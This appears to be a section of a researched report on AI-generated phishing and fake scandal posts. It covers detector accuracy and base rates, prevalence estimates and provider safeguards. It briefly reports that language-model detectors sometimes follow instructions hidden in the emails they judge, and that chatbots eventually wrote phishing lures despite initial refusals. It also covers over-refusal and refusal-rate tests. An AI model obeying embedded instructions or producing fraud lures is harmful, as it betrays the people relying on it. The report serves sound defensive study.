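Detectors, like the readers who sorted emails, can do well in a test but produce mostly false alarms in real mail, where phishing is rarer. If an organisation receives 100,000 messages and 1% are phishing, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 900 phishing messages and 990 legitimate ones.

| | Phishing | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 990 |
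| Not flagged | 100 | 98,010 |

The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only 48% (900 of 1,890). In a test set with equal numbers of phishing and harmless messages, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. To reach 90% precision on the organisation's mail, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) reported this effect in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. GPT-4o classified 95% of emails correctly when half of them were phishing. In a set of 179 emails with nine phishing messages, it caught eight of the nine but also flagged 17 harmless emails, so only 32% of the emails it flagged were phishing. The exact percentage is uncertain because the set contained so few phishing emails.

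The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does with the messages it flags. A warning banner on 990 harmless messages is a nuisance, and people may learn to ignore it. If the software deletes those messages, some recipients could miss an invoice or a job offer.

### Is subtle persuasion harder to detect?

Scandal posts don't always contain a link or a request for a password, so a detector may have to rely on how the text tries to persuade readers. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested this with Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 model-written texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. They started with persuasive texts written by people. The English ones came from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and Reddit debates.

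Four models wrote several versions of each text. The same four models then acted as detectors, sorting persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones. The table compares their average F1 score in English with their score on the human originals.

| Model-written version | Change in F1 score |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.7% |
| Subtler persuasion | −20.4% |
| More intense persuasion | +5.3% |
| New text based on a short summary | +9.8% |

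Overt persuasion by a model was therefore easier to detect than human persuasion, and subtle persuasion by a model was harder. The pattern was the same in the other five languages. When models write freely, their persuasion tends to be obvious, which makes it easier to detect.

The subtle texts could have been harder to detect because they were no longer persuasive. To check for this, two people reviewed 400 of the collection's English texts. They agreed that about 98% were persuasive and matched the requested style. But nobody measured whether the texts changed readers' minds, so the subtle versions may be both harder to detect and less effective.

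Persuaficial also doesn't test whether software can detect deception. A diplomat's post or a Reddit argument can be both persuasive and true. A detector that flagged all persuasion would flag ordinary opinion columns too.

### Language models as phishing detectors

People can use a general-purpose language model as a detector, without special training, by asking it whether a message is phishing. Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, reported an average F1 score of 0.96 for GPT-4 on five collections of emails. GPT-4 is now an old model, and several of the collections are much older. Some have been public for so long that GPT-4 may have been trained on them.

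In the same study, Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.96 on the Nazario collection of phishing emails. But it caught only six of 20 phishing emails from that collection when Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal tested it in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025). Ganiuly and Smaiyl had shown the model three examples first, which may explain part of the difference. In the second study, the model's explanations closely matched its verdicts even though most of its verdicts on phishing were wrong, so an explanation that fits the verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

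#### The effect of instructions

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) is the largest test of how instructions affect these detectors. Litvak had 11 models judge 2,000 emails under ten system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer gives a model. This produced 220,000 judgments. A language model wrote all of the emails, half of which were phishing and half harmless.

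The table shows three of the system prompts, with results averaged across the models.

| Priority in the instructions | Phishing missed | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 7% | 57% |
| A balance of security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Efficiency | 55% | 26% |

The most extreme case was GPT-4o-mini, which missed less than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions prioritized security and 97% when they prioritized efficiency. Under the security instructions, it also blocked about 83% of the harmless emails, so most of the improvement in recall came from flagging nearly every email.

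The models did much better with more specific instructions. When Litvak told them to compare the sender's address with the links, GPT-4o-mini reached 93.7% recall with a 3.8% false positive rate. That still wouldn't be good enough to block mail automatically in the organisation above. If 1% of its mail were phishing, the model would catch 937 phishing messages and block about 3,760 harmless ones.

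Even the 3.8% is probably too low for real mail. In 98.4% of the harmless test emails, the links led to the sender's own domain, but people often send links to shared documents or video calls on other sites. When Litvak tested 100 harmless emails with links like these, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89. Recall also fell sharply on phishing that the check was poorly suited to detect.

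Litvak argues that narrow instructions can make capable models worse, because the models stop considering other evidence. Under one such instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell from 94.6% to 75.4%. But when its recall was 94.6%, it also blocked 81% of the harmless emails. Under another specific prompt, it caught 90.9% of the phishing and blocked only 7.1% of the harmless emails, which is far more useful.

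Only four of the 110 combinations of model and instructions met Litvak's standard for practical use, which heavily penalises false positive rates above 10%. Organisations therefore need to test the exact combination they plan to use, preferably on their own mail. Litvak also recommends giving the model outside information, such as the age of a web domain or reports of known threats.

#### Other languages and hostile instructions

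Hasan and colleagues found that false positives increased when they translated emails from English into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

| Model | False positive rate in English | Average in the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

The model with the fewest false alarms in English therefore no longer had the fewest in the other languages. The emails were translations and may have seemed less natural than messages people wrote in those languages, so the increase could be smaller in real mail.

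Unlike older filters, a language model may also follow instructions hidden in the message it is supposed to judge. Attempts to exploit this weakness succeeded in 1% to 3% of the tests in the main experiment by Hasan and colleagues. That rate is low, but the experiment used models from 2025 or earlier and tried only a few simple methods.

### Can a language model recognise a false story?

An invented scandal is harder for a model to judge than a phishing lure, because the text may not show whether the accusation is true. Without access to outside sources, the model has to rely on what it learned in training and on how the story sounds.

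Singh (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, had three small open-weight models judge news articles before and after rewrites that changed the style but not the facts. The models did well on the originals but much worse on the rewritten articles, and in the hardest test they did worse than random guessing. They remained just as confident, so a system that sent only the uncertain cases to people for review would miss many of these errors.

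Models can also mislabel true stories as fake because of their subject. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested four models on real articles about celebrities' lives and about public affairs. GPT-5.2 wrongly called the celebrity articles fake 8.8 percentage points more often than the public affairs articles, and DeepSeek-V3.2 10.1 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference.

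The gap mostly remained when Lai rewrote the celebrity stories in the style of hard news, so tone wasn't the only cause. In a sample of the errors, the models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify or regarded entertainment journalism as less reliable. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news halved its false positives, but similar instructions hardly helped GPT-5.2.

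This matters for scandal posts because real scandals often involve private life too. Lai mentions the National Enquirer's report that the American politician John Edwards was having an affair. Major outlets at first declined to pursue the story, but it turned out to be true. A detector that flags such stories as deceptive could catch invented scandals but also suppress accurate reporting.

### Does detecting machine authorship help?

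Detectors of machine authorship look for patterns typical of model-written text. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since model-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

Lai cites 2020 research by Schuster and colleagues in which analysing style could identify machine-written text but couldn't separate honest uses of a model from misleading ones. In 2023, Su and colleagues found that fake news detectors sometimes mistake machine-written text for false text. The detectors caught fake news more readily when a model had written it, but also labelled real news as fake after a model had paraphrased it.

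Light editing causes a similar problem. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written research abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and that another detector, GPTZero, flagged 38% to 49%. Their vendors advertise false positive rates below 1%.

Not all of these flags are strictly errors, since a model had changed the text. But they would be serious errors in an email filter that treated machine authorship as a sign of fraud. The detectors also recognised fewer than 4% of the model-written abstracts once software had disguised their style.

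*ARB* (2026) tested detectors on text that a model had rewritten. Several remained fairly stable when the model had rewritten its own text but did much worse when it had rewritten a person's. The usual tests, which include only text written entirely by people or entirely by models, can therefore make detectors look more reliable than they are on the mixed writing common in offices.

An authorship detector can still help investigators. If several supposedly independent news sites publish text that appears to come from the same model, investigators have a reason to look for other links between the sites. The match doesn't prove the sites are connected, because many unrelated people use the same models.

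### What a university's filter missed

Czybik and colleagues tested the German university's commercial spam filter and threat management system against their attacks, and it flagged only one of 3,949 messages. This must have been a separate test, because the messages in the click experiment bypassed the filter.

The result shows that well-written phishing can get past a commercial product almost every time, but it does not show that machine authorship was the reason. The researchers say that human-like wording makes phishing hard to filter whether a person or a model writes it, and they do not report how many ordinary phishing emails the same filter catches. The links in the experiment also led to a harmless training page, and a filter might have caught more messages if they had linked to a site already known for stealing passwords.

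A campaign can be easier to detect than a single message. The pipeline chose from only 12 invented senders for thousands of employees, and Czybik and colleagues say the senders' names would have been a reliable signal for a filter. But someone first has to notice the pattern, perhaps from employees' reports, and an attacker can change it in the next campaign.

### Checking the sender

Email systems can use standards such as SPF and DKIM to check whether a message comes from the domain in its address. These checks make a bank's address harder to forge, but they don't show that an unfamiliar domain is trustworthy. They also don't help when an attacker has taken over a real account.

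*Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) proposes software that learns how each person normally writes, then checks whether a new email fits the account owner's style. This could reveal an impersonator even if the message contains no link or urgent request.

The researchers built their test data from Enron's emails, which date from before anyone wrote office mail with a language model. An employee who starts using one may suddenly seem like a different person to the software. An impersonator with access to the account could also have a model imitate the owner's old messages.

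### Finding coordinated accounts

Platforms can look for similar signals around scandal posts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) distinguishes detection at the level of the account, the content and the campaign. An account's age, profile or behaviour may look suspicious. People usually mix activities such as reading, liking and posting, while automated accounts can be more repetitive. In a campaign, many accounts may become active at the same moment.

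According to the survey, many tests of bot detectors give inflated results because they randomly divide one dataset into training and test data. A better test would use data from later events or another platform, since bots' behaviour changes over time.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) studied how well software can find model-written campaigns on Telegram. They inserted their own campaigns into a collection of 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, because researchers rarely know which real accounts are working together. They could then check which of the inserted posts each detector found.

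Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting worked only while a campaign showed those patterns. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did better and could match posts across languages. It found campaigns that posted heavily but missed those that posted little.

It also wrongly flagged real channels, more often for some political perspectives than for others. Channels with similar views often discuss the same events in similar terms without secretly coordinating. Forwarding a post quickly doesn't prove coordination either, since about one in ten forwarded posts in the collection appeared within roughly two minutes of the original.

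The researchers also repeated the test using models to simulate the ordinary channels. All the detectors failed because the simulated channels were about 40 times more similar in meaning to one another than the real ones were, so the campaign no longer stood out. Simulations like this can't yet replace tests on real posts.

### Protections that don't depend on reading the text

Since some lures will get past both software and readers, organisations can also use technical controls to limit the damage that follows a click. Czybik and colleagues consider these controls the most reliable and scalable protection against phishing. This recommendation is based on wider security practice, because their experiment measured only clicks.

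| Protection | How it limits the damage |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | A stolen password isn't enough to log in |
| Least privilege | Each account has only the access its owner needs |
| Network segmentation | An intruder can't move freely between systems |
| Application allowlists and sandboxes | Unapproved programs can't run, or run only in isolation |
| Monitoring and incident response | Staff can find and isolate an affected system quickly |

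These measures work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the lure. Someone in a large organisation will probably click, so what an attacker can do with one employee's account matters more than a small difference in click rates.

No single measure covers every kind of phishing. Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop someone from paying a fake invoice, for example. An organisation can reduce that risk by requiring a second person to approve new bank details after calling a known phone number to check them.

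Czybik and colleagues also suggest publishing less unnecessary information about staff, although universities and public bodies often have to publish names and contact details. The benefit is uncertain, because in their experiment the employees with the longest profiles clicked least on the pipeline's lures. Removing a few details from a long profile may therefore help little, but removing the only public page linked to an address would have left the pipeline with nothing to use.

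Someone named in a fabricated scandal post has no equivalent protection. The damage doesn't depend on access to an account, so that person has to rely on platforms, journalists and readers to check the accusation.

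## How much of this text is in real use?

Criminals and propagandists certainly use language models, but nobody has a reliable count of how often. The best estimate for email is that models wrote or reworked about half of spam and a seventh of one kind of targeted fraud in April 2025. Two higher figures are widely quoted, but the evidence for both is weaker than their wording suggests.

### Why is it hard to count?

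An email carries no record of who or what wrote it. Researchers have to infer authorship with a detector, which makes mistakes in both directions. If it catches a share c of the model-written emails and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the true share of model-written emails is:

true share = (share flagged − f) ÷ (c − f)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of model-written emails and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 35% of a collection, the true share of model-written emails is 40%, and if it flags 5%, the true share is zero. Researchers can make this correction only if they know both error rates, and criminals' emails may differ from the ones used to measure those rates.

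Each source also covers a different part of the traffic. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first three months of 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) for the whole of 2025. A security company sees the mail its customers receive and can classify only the attacks it notices. A company that runs a language model can see what its users ask for, so it doesn't need a detector. But it can't see what people do with a rival's model or an open-weight one.

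Many of the published figures come from companies that sell protection against phishing. The figures may still be right, but these companies benefit when the threat looks large and new, so it matters whether they explain their methods.

### The best estimate for email

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analyses hundreds of thousands of malicious emails from early 2022 to April 2025. The email security company Barracuda had detected them in its customers' mail. Some of the researchers work for Barracuda and others for universities, including Columbia.

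The researchers used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a dividing line. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before then, so any that a detector flagged were false positives. This gave them a false positive rate for real malicious mail, which can differ a lot from the essays and news articles that developers often test detectors on. They also had models write a varied set of emails to measure how many each detector caught.

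Three detectors run on the whole collection all showed a steady rise in model-written email after ChatGPT's release. According to the most precise detector, models had generated at least 51% of spam by April 2025, but only about 14% of business email compromise, a type of fraud in which the attacker typically poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment.

The researchers call these estimates conservative. Their detector rarely flags human writing but misses some model-written emails, so its count is more likely to be too low than too high.

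Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) attributes the gap between the two kinds of mail to the precision that payment fraud requires. Fraudulent payment requests typically go to one senior person, such as a chief financial officer. A fraudster who sends a few valuable messages also saves less by automating the writing than a spammer who sends millions. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because payment requests can be very short, and short texts give detectors less evidence.

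Spam includes unwanted advertising as well as fraud, so the 51% figure isn't an estimate for phishing. TechRadar overstated the figure in the headline of *Major spam email warning*, which claimed that AI now generates "almost all of your junk mail".

The estimate has other limits:

- **Human style may have changed.** People who read and edit a lot of model-written text may have started to write like it. The detectors would then flag more human emails in 2025 than they did in 2022.
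- **Emails aren't attackers.** Hao and colleagues found signs that attackers use models to produce many versions of one message. A few busy spammers could therefore account for much of the 51%.
- **Honest mail has changed too.** Without the same measurement for ordinary business email, the figures don't show whether criminals use models more than anyone else does.
- **The data are old.** They end in April 2025, and the share has probably grown since.

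A detector may also flag an email as "generated" when a model has only corrected a human draft. The researchers found that attackers use models to polish their emails, and Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to reduce typing and grammar errors, "rather than altering attack strategies".

### Where does the 82.6% figure come from?

KnowBe4, which sells email security and staff training, reported that 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed "exhibited some use of AI", as quoted by IT Security Guru (2025). The figure, from KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025), covers 15 September 2024 to 14 February 2025 and draws on data from Defend, the company's own email filter.

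"Some use of AI" could include an email that a model wrote from start to finish, one that a model translated, and one in which software changed a single word. KnowBe4 announced the finding without defining "some use" or giving a false positive rate, so readers can't correct it with the formula above.

MediaPost's *Phishing For AI* adds that the 82.6% was a 53.5% increase on the year before. If that is a relative increase, the earlier share was about 54%. KnowBe4 also found AI in 92% of polymorphic attacks, which use many emails that differ only in small details. Simple software can make such changes without a language model. If KnowBe4 counted this variation as a sign of AI, its total would be too high.

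In April 2026, KnowBe4 announced that the share had grown, under the headline *KnowBe4 Research Finds 86% of Phishing Attacks are AI Driven*. *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (The Register, 2026) reports a weaker claim, that nearly 86% of phishing campaigns involved "some sort of use of AI". A campaign is also a different unit from an email, since one campaign can include thousands of messages. The change from 82.6% to 86% may therefore not be a real trend.

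| Source | What it counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam generated by a model | April 2025 | At least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | Business email compromise generated by a model | April 2025 | At least 14% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing emails with some use of AI | September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing campaigns with some use of AI | Six months to April 2026 | Nearly 86% |

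The 82.6% figure and the two estimates by Hao and colleagues come from about the same time. The difference could come from the definition of AI use, the kind of mail or detector errors. The academic estimates are the better guide to how much text models write, because the researchers measured how often their detectors were wrong.

### Where does the claim of 54% against 12% come from?

In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025) gave click rates of 54% for phishing emails automated with AI and 12% for ordinary ones. It also said that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, and for that claim it cited an experiment with 101 volunteers by Heiding and colleagues.

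Microsoft's report has no separate footnote for the click rates, but they almost certainly come from the same experiment. Heiding and colleagues reported click rates of 54% for their automated emails and 12% for their control group, and a profit increase of up to 50 times. Microsoft's report gives all three numbers in one paragraph. Microsoft could in principle have found the same two click rates in its own data, but it would first have had to identify which real emails AI had written.

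Later versions present the result as if it came from real attacks. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) claims that AI-enhanced campaigns "now achieve" 54%. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) says "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%" when attackers use AI, and doesn't mention the experiment. It also calls the difference between 12% and 54% a 450% increase, but 54 is 4.5 times 12, which is an increase of 350%.

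The claim then returned to academic research. Chen and colleagues cite the 2026 post in their introduction for the click rate of "AI-enabled phishing operations", and cite KnowBe4's 82.6% in the same sentence. A reader who finds the 54% in a study, a company report and an academic survey could easily count one piece of evidence as three.

The retelling also left out the most important comparison, which is that human experts in the experiment got 54% too. The gap between 54% and 12% therefore mostly reflects the difference between tailored emails and one crude piece of spam.

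### What do threat reports add?

Companies that run AI services or defend against attacks publish reports on the misuse they have observed. These reports are better evidence of how attackers use models than of how often they do, because they describe the cases that investigators happened to find.

According to Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), most malicious use of AI consists of producing text, code or media. Attackers use models to draft phishing lures, translate content and summarise stolen data, while people still choose the goals, targets and timing of attacks. Microsoft's April 2026 post also describes attacks that are typically directed by a person. This fits the interviews with people from scam compounds, who used ChatGPT every day but described no fully automated scam.

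Microsoft's newest annual report, *MDDR* (2026), published in October, suggests that this division of work is beginning to shift, with AI agents starting to automate more of the steps in an attack. Its summary still lists phishing and impersonation among the most common ways to get into an organisation. The report describes these as known techniques that remain effective while AI changes their "speed, scale, and personalization".

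There is less evidence about fabricated posts. Microsoft's 2025 report shows rapid growth in the number of AI-made items it attributes to governments, and describes a shift from a few spectacular fakes to large volumes of material. Most of its examples are voices and videos, such as digital copies of trusted news presenters, so the growth could have little to do with text. The closest figure from a social media platform comes from Drolsbach and colleagues, who found that about 7% of the misleading posts they studied on X contained AI-generated content, but again, most of those had an image or a video.

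The number of items is also a poor guide to how many people see them. CopyCop's AI-written articles reached almost nobody in 2024, while the false Macron story got a million views within a day. People had staged that story, and paid accounts may have helped spread it, so its views don't measure what a language model can achieve.

### What do official loss figures include?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from victims of online crime, mostly in the United States. It first counted complaints involving AI separately in its report on 2025.

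| | All complaints | Complaints that refer to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Average loss | $20,699 | About $39,900 | |

PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* describes these complaints as ones that refer to AI, which doesn't mean an investigator has shown that a model wrote the message. The category also covers much more than text. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and videos of public figures or relatives.

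The FBI thinks the true numbers could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Any undercount is likely to be larger for text than for voices and videos, because a victim may notice a strange voice on the phone but has little reason to mention AI after reading a well-written email. Some victims probably also blame AI for scams that didn't use it.

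The average loss in these complaints is about twice the overall average, but this doesn't mean that AI doubles what a criminal can steal. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million lost, or 71%, and they cause large losses with or without AI. They cost victims $8.6 billion in 2025, more than any other crime on the FBI's list, and about 7% of that was AI-related.

Chen and colleagues, citing the FBI, put the losses from phishing that involved language models at just over $10.3 million, about 1% of the losses linked to AI. The FBI's category is AI in general, so this figure may include phishing that used other kinds of AI. It may also leave out some losses, because phishing is often only the first step in a crime. When a stolen password leads to a fraudulent transfer, the loss may appear under business email compromise, which cost victims $3 billion. The FBI warned that fraudsters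 could use AI for this crime too, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

### Cheaper crime or new criminals?

Most of the direct evidence supports the view that language models make existing crime cheaper without changing who commits it or who becomes a target. Hao and colleagues found that attackers used models to polish familiar kinds of email, and that this use had spread much faster in bulk spam than in targeted fraud.

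Broad counts of phishing have not surged either. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* counts 3.8 million attacks in 2025, compared with 3.76 million in 2024. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from about 300,000 in 2023, a number that Heiding and colleagues cite, to 191,561 in 2025.

Neither count rules out a large effect. APWG counts phishing websites, not emails, so attackers could send many more messages, or better ones, without changing the total. APWG's count also depends on what its members and the public report. FBI complaints may fall because people have grown used to phishing and stopped reporting it.

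The case for a deeper change is that models lower the barriers of language and cost. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, tailored lures cost about 3 cents each. Microsoft went further in an April 2026 post, arguing that a motivated individual can now launch attacks that once required the resources of a state or a large criminal group, but it gave no count of such newcomers.

The same post shows that newcomers could also subscribe to Tycoon2FA, a service that sent tens of millions of phishing emails a month and could defeat many forms of multi-factor authentication by stealing the login session. Microsoft links it to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. At its peak, it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. Customers could combine it with other services that supplied templates, sent the emails or turned stolen access into money, so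 they needed little skill in writing or anything else.

In early 2026, Microsoft, Europol and other partners seized 330 of the service's domains. Microsoft says the seizure contributed to lasting declines in several major phishing techniques in the second quarter, although attackers also turned to Microsoft Teams and more automated methods. The declines suggest that wording is not the main obstacle to phishing, because attackers could still write all the lures they wanted after the seizure.

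A deeper change may first become visible in targeted fraud. APWG recorded 136% more business email compromise attacks seeking wire transfers in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and the count doesn't separate AI-written messages from others. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers on the email study, expects cheap voice cloning to make this kind of fraud much more effective, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*.

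Counting model-written emails can't show whether models are changing who commits fraud and against whom, because an experienced criminal and a newcomer may use the same model in the same way. Data on offenders and victims would be better evidence. If models are causing such a change, police should find more offenders who don't speak their victims' language, and more people with little money or power should receive tailored messages.

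## What have AI providers done to prevent it, and does it work?

Companies that run language models on their own computers use several safeguards against misuse, each relying on different information. The evidence suggests that these safeguards stop many openly harmful requests and some organised operations, but often fail against a persistent user.

| Safeguard | What it examines | What it can miss |
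|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Nothing by themselves | Anyone who ignores them |
| Training to refuse | The conversation so far | What the user does with the text |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | A harmful purpose that doesn't show in the wording |
| Account monitoring | Many conversations and the accounts behind them | Use of other companies' models |
| Shared reports | Evidence from several organisations | Operations that nobody has noticed |
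| Watermarks and labels | The finished text | Whether the text is deceptive |

### Why is intent hard to see?

A lure resembles ordinary business mail, and a fake exposé resembles journalism or fiction. Both also have honest uses. Security trainers need realistic lures for exercises, and a novelist may need a newspaper story about a fictional corrupt minister. A reporter with real evidence may ask for the same draft as someone who made up the accusation, and the model usually can't check the evidence.

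Stricter refusals also block honest users. Suppose a company receives a million requests for business emails, and 1,000 of them come from fraudsters. A model that refuses 95% of the fraudulent requests and 1% of the honest ones would block 950 fraudulent requests and 9,990 honest ones.

Industry insiders told Reuters in 2025 that companies fear losing users to less restrictive competitors if their models refuse too much. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, said models often reject legitimate requests and answer illegitimate ones, partly because companies have to keep their products competitive.

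### Rules for users

Anthropic forbids using its Claude models for phishing and other scams. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company also forbids using them to run deceptive political campaigns or to create fake digital content to influence political debate. These rules don't stop anyone by themselves, but they guide the models' training and give the company grounds to close accounts.

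Providers' rules mostly forbid certain purposes, not kinds of text. For example, they allow campaign posts, but not if one person writes them under the names of a hundred invented citizens. To enforce that rule, the provider has to find out who is behind the posts.

Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* compares the three companies' plans and notes that no other major platform had yet released a statement on generative AI for the midterms.

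### A test with 2,200 election requests

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of whether models refuse to write political falsehoods. It covers 13 models released between February 2019 and April 2024, all now old.

The researchers wrote 2,200 requests that could serve a disinformation campaign in the UK. Half concerned false information about voting, and the rest false claims about 50 members of Parliament, such as an accusation of misusing campaign funds. The requests covered four stages of a campaign: a news article, profiles for fake accounts, posts about the article and replies to those posts. The researchers did not try to get around refusals.

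Most models complied. Across all 13 models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for claims about politicians and 6.8% for false voting information. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of either type of request. Another 17.5% and 21.4% of the answers, respectively, avoided the task without openly refusing, for instance by taking a more neutral tone. This may reflect poor writing ability rather than caution, because the five oldest models, which often wrote poorly, gave most of the evasive or incoherent answers.

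These low rates don't always mean that safety training failed. Some of the models came out before developers routinely trained models to refuse, and many of the requests looked harmless. Of the 2,200 requests in the test's design, 200 asked only for a short profile of a resident of some town, and 250 concerned a claim that a politician had approved a nuclear power station. About a fifth of the "malicious" requests therefore contained no accusation of wrongdoing and no false voting information. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't argue that models should refuse all of the requests.

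The researchers also asked 50 harmless questions about elections and policy. They conclude that the models that refused malicious requests also refused harmless ones. Their detailed results support this for Llama 2 and Gemma, but not for Gemini 1.0 Pro, which refused none of the harmless questions. Two other models refused harmless questions because they lacked current information, not because they were too cautious.

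The three models that refused most often were also inconsistent in what they refused. They refused more often when asked for a right-wing voice than a left-wing one. They were also more likely to refuse false claims about women than about men, and about Labour politicians than about Conservatives. The researchers suggest that the training data may explain this.

#### Did the text pass as human?

In the second part of the study, 2,340 people in the UK judged whether texts came from a person or a model. Each participant saw texts from one of the 13 models mixed with an equal number written by another research team. The researchers define "humanness" as the share of judgments in which people labelled a model's text as human.

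Nine of the 13 models scored above 50%. Llama 3 scored highest, at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. People labelled text from both models as human more often than text that people had written. The average across models was 53% for claims about a politician in a left-wing voice, 48% for the same claims in a right-wing voice and 44% for false news about a local election date. Models may have been worse at local detail, but the texts also differed in other ways.

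A score above 50% doesn't mean that the text was especially convincing. Participants could guess that about half of the texts were machine-written, so when they judged more of a model's texts to be human, they tended to judge fewer of the human-written texts that way. The human writers were also researchers, not experienced propagandists. Readers had trouble recognising the models' writing, but the experiment didn't measure whether they believed the claims.

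### Do newer models refuse more?

Results for newer models vary widely. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked several models to write propaganda. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 complied. OpenAI made GPT-4o as well as three of the models that refused, so even models from the same company responded differently. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

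In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, three of the four leading models from early 2026 usually argued for conspiracy theories when told to.

Anthropic's own tests gave much better results. In April 2026 the company reported testing its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. An appropriate response meant refusing a harmful request or answering a legitimate one, so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

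Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If a model makes no errors in n independent tests, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about:

3 ÷ n

With 300 harmful requests, that is 1%. A larger uncertainty is that the requests may not resemble those of a careful propagandist. Anthropic based them on how people talk to Claude about elections, but its harmful examples include direct attempts to produce election misinformation, which are easier to recognise than a request for an article that looks routine.

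Scores were lower in simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 46% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and one success doesn't produce a whole campaign, but a high refusal rate still may not stop a persistent user.

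Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place. With the safeguards removed, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. The company says these models would still need substantial human direction. The difference in results suggests that the safeguards had a large effect.

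More recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's testing, show uneven progress:

- **Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026):** Anthropic found that it asked about the purpose of a request earlier than previous models did. It refused malicious requests in the company's cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.
- **Claude Opus 5 (July 2026):** According to Anthropic, it kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models.
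- **Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026):** Anthropic reports that it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. However, it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's own chat service improved its answers.

The results for Opus 5 suggest that a model can get better at refusing harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. But these tests combine many kinds of harm, so they don't show how often any of the models would write a phishing lure.

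### What did Reuters find?

In September 2025 Reuters published a test of whether ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI would help with phishing aimed at older people. Most of them refused openly fraudulent requests at first, but the refusals were inconsistent, and all six chatbots eventually wrote deceptive messages. Heiding and Lermen sent some of these messages to the older volunteers described earlier.

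Part of the inconsistency arises because models choose each token partly by chance. A model may refuse a borderline request one time and answer it the next, so testing each request only once can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

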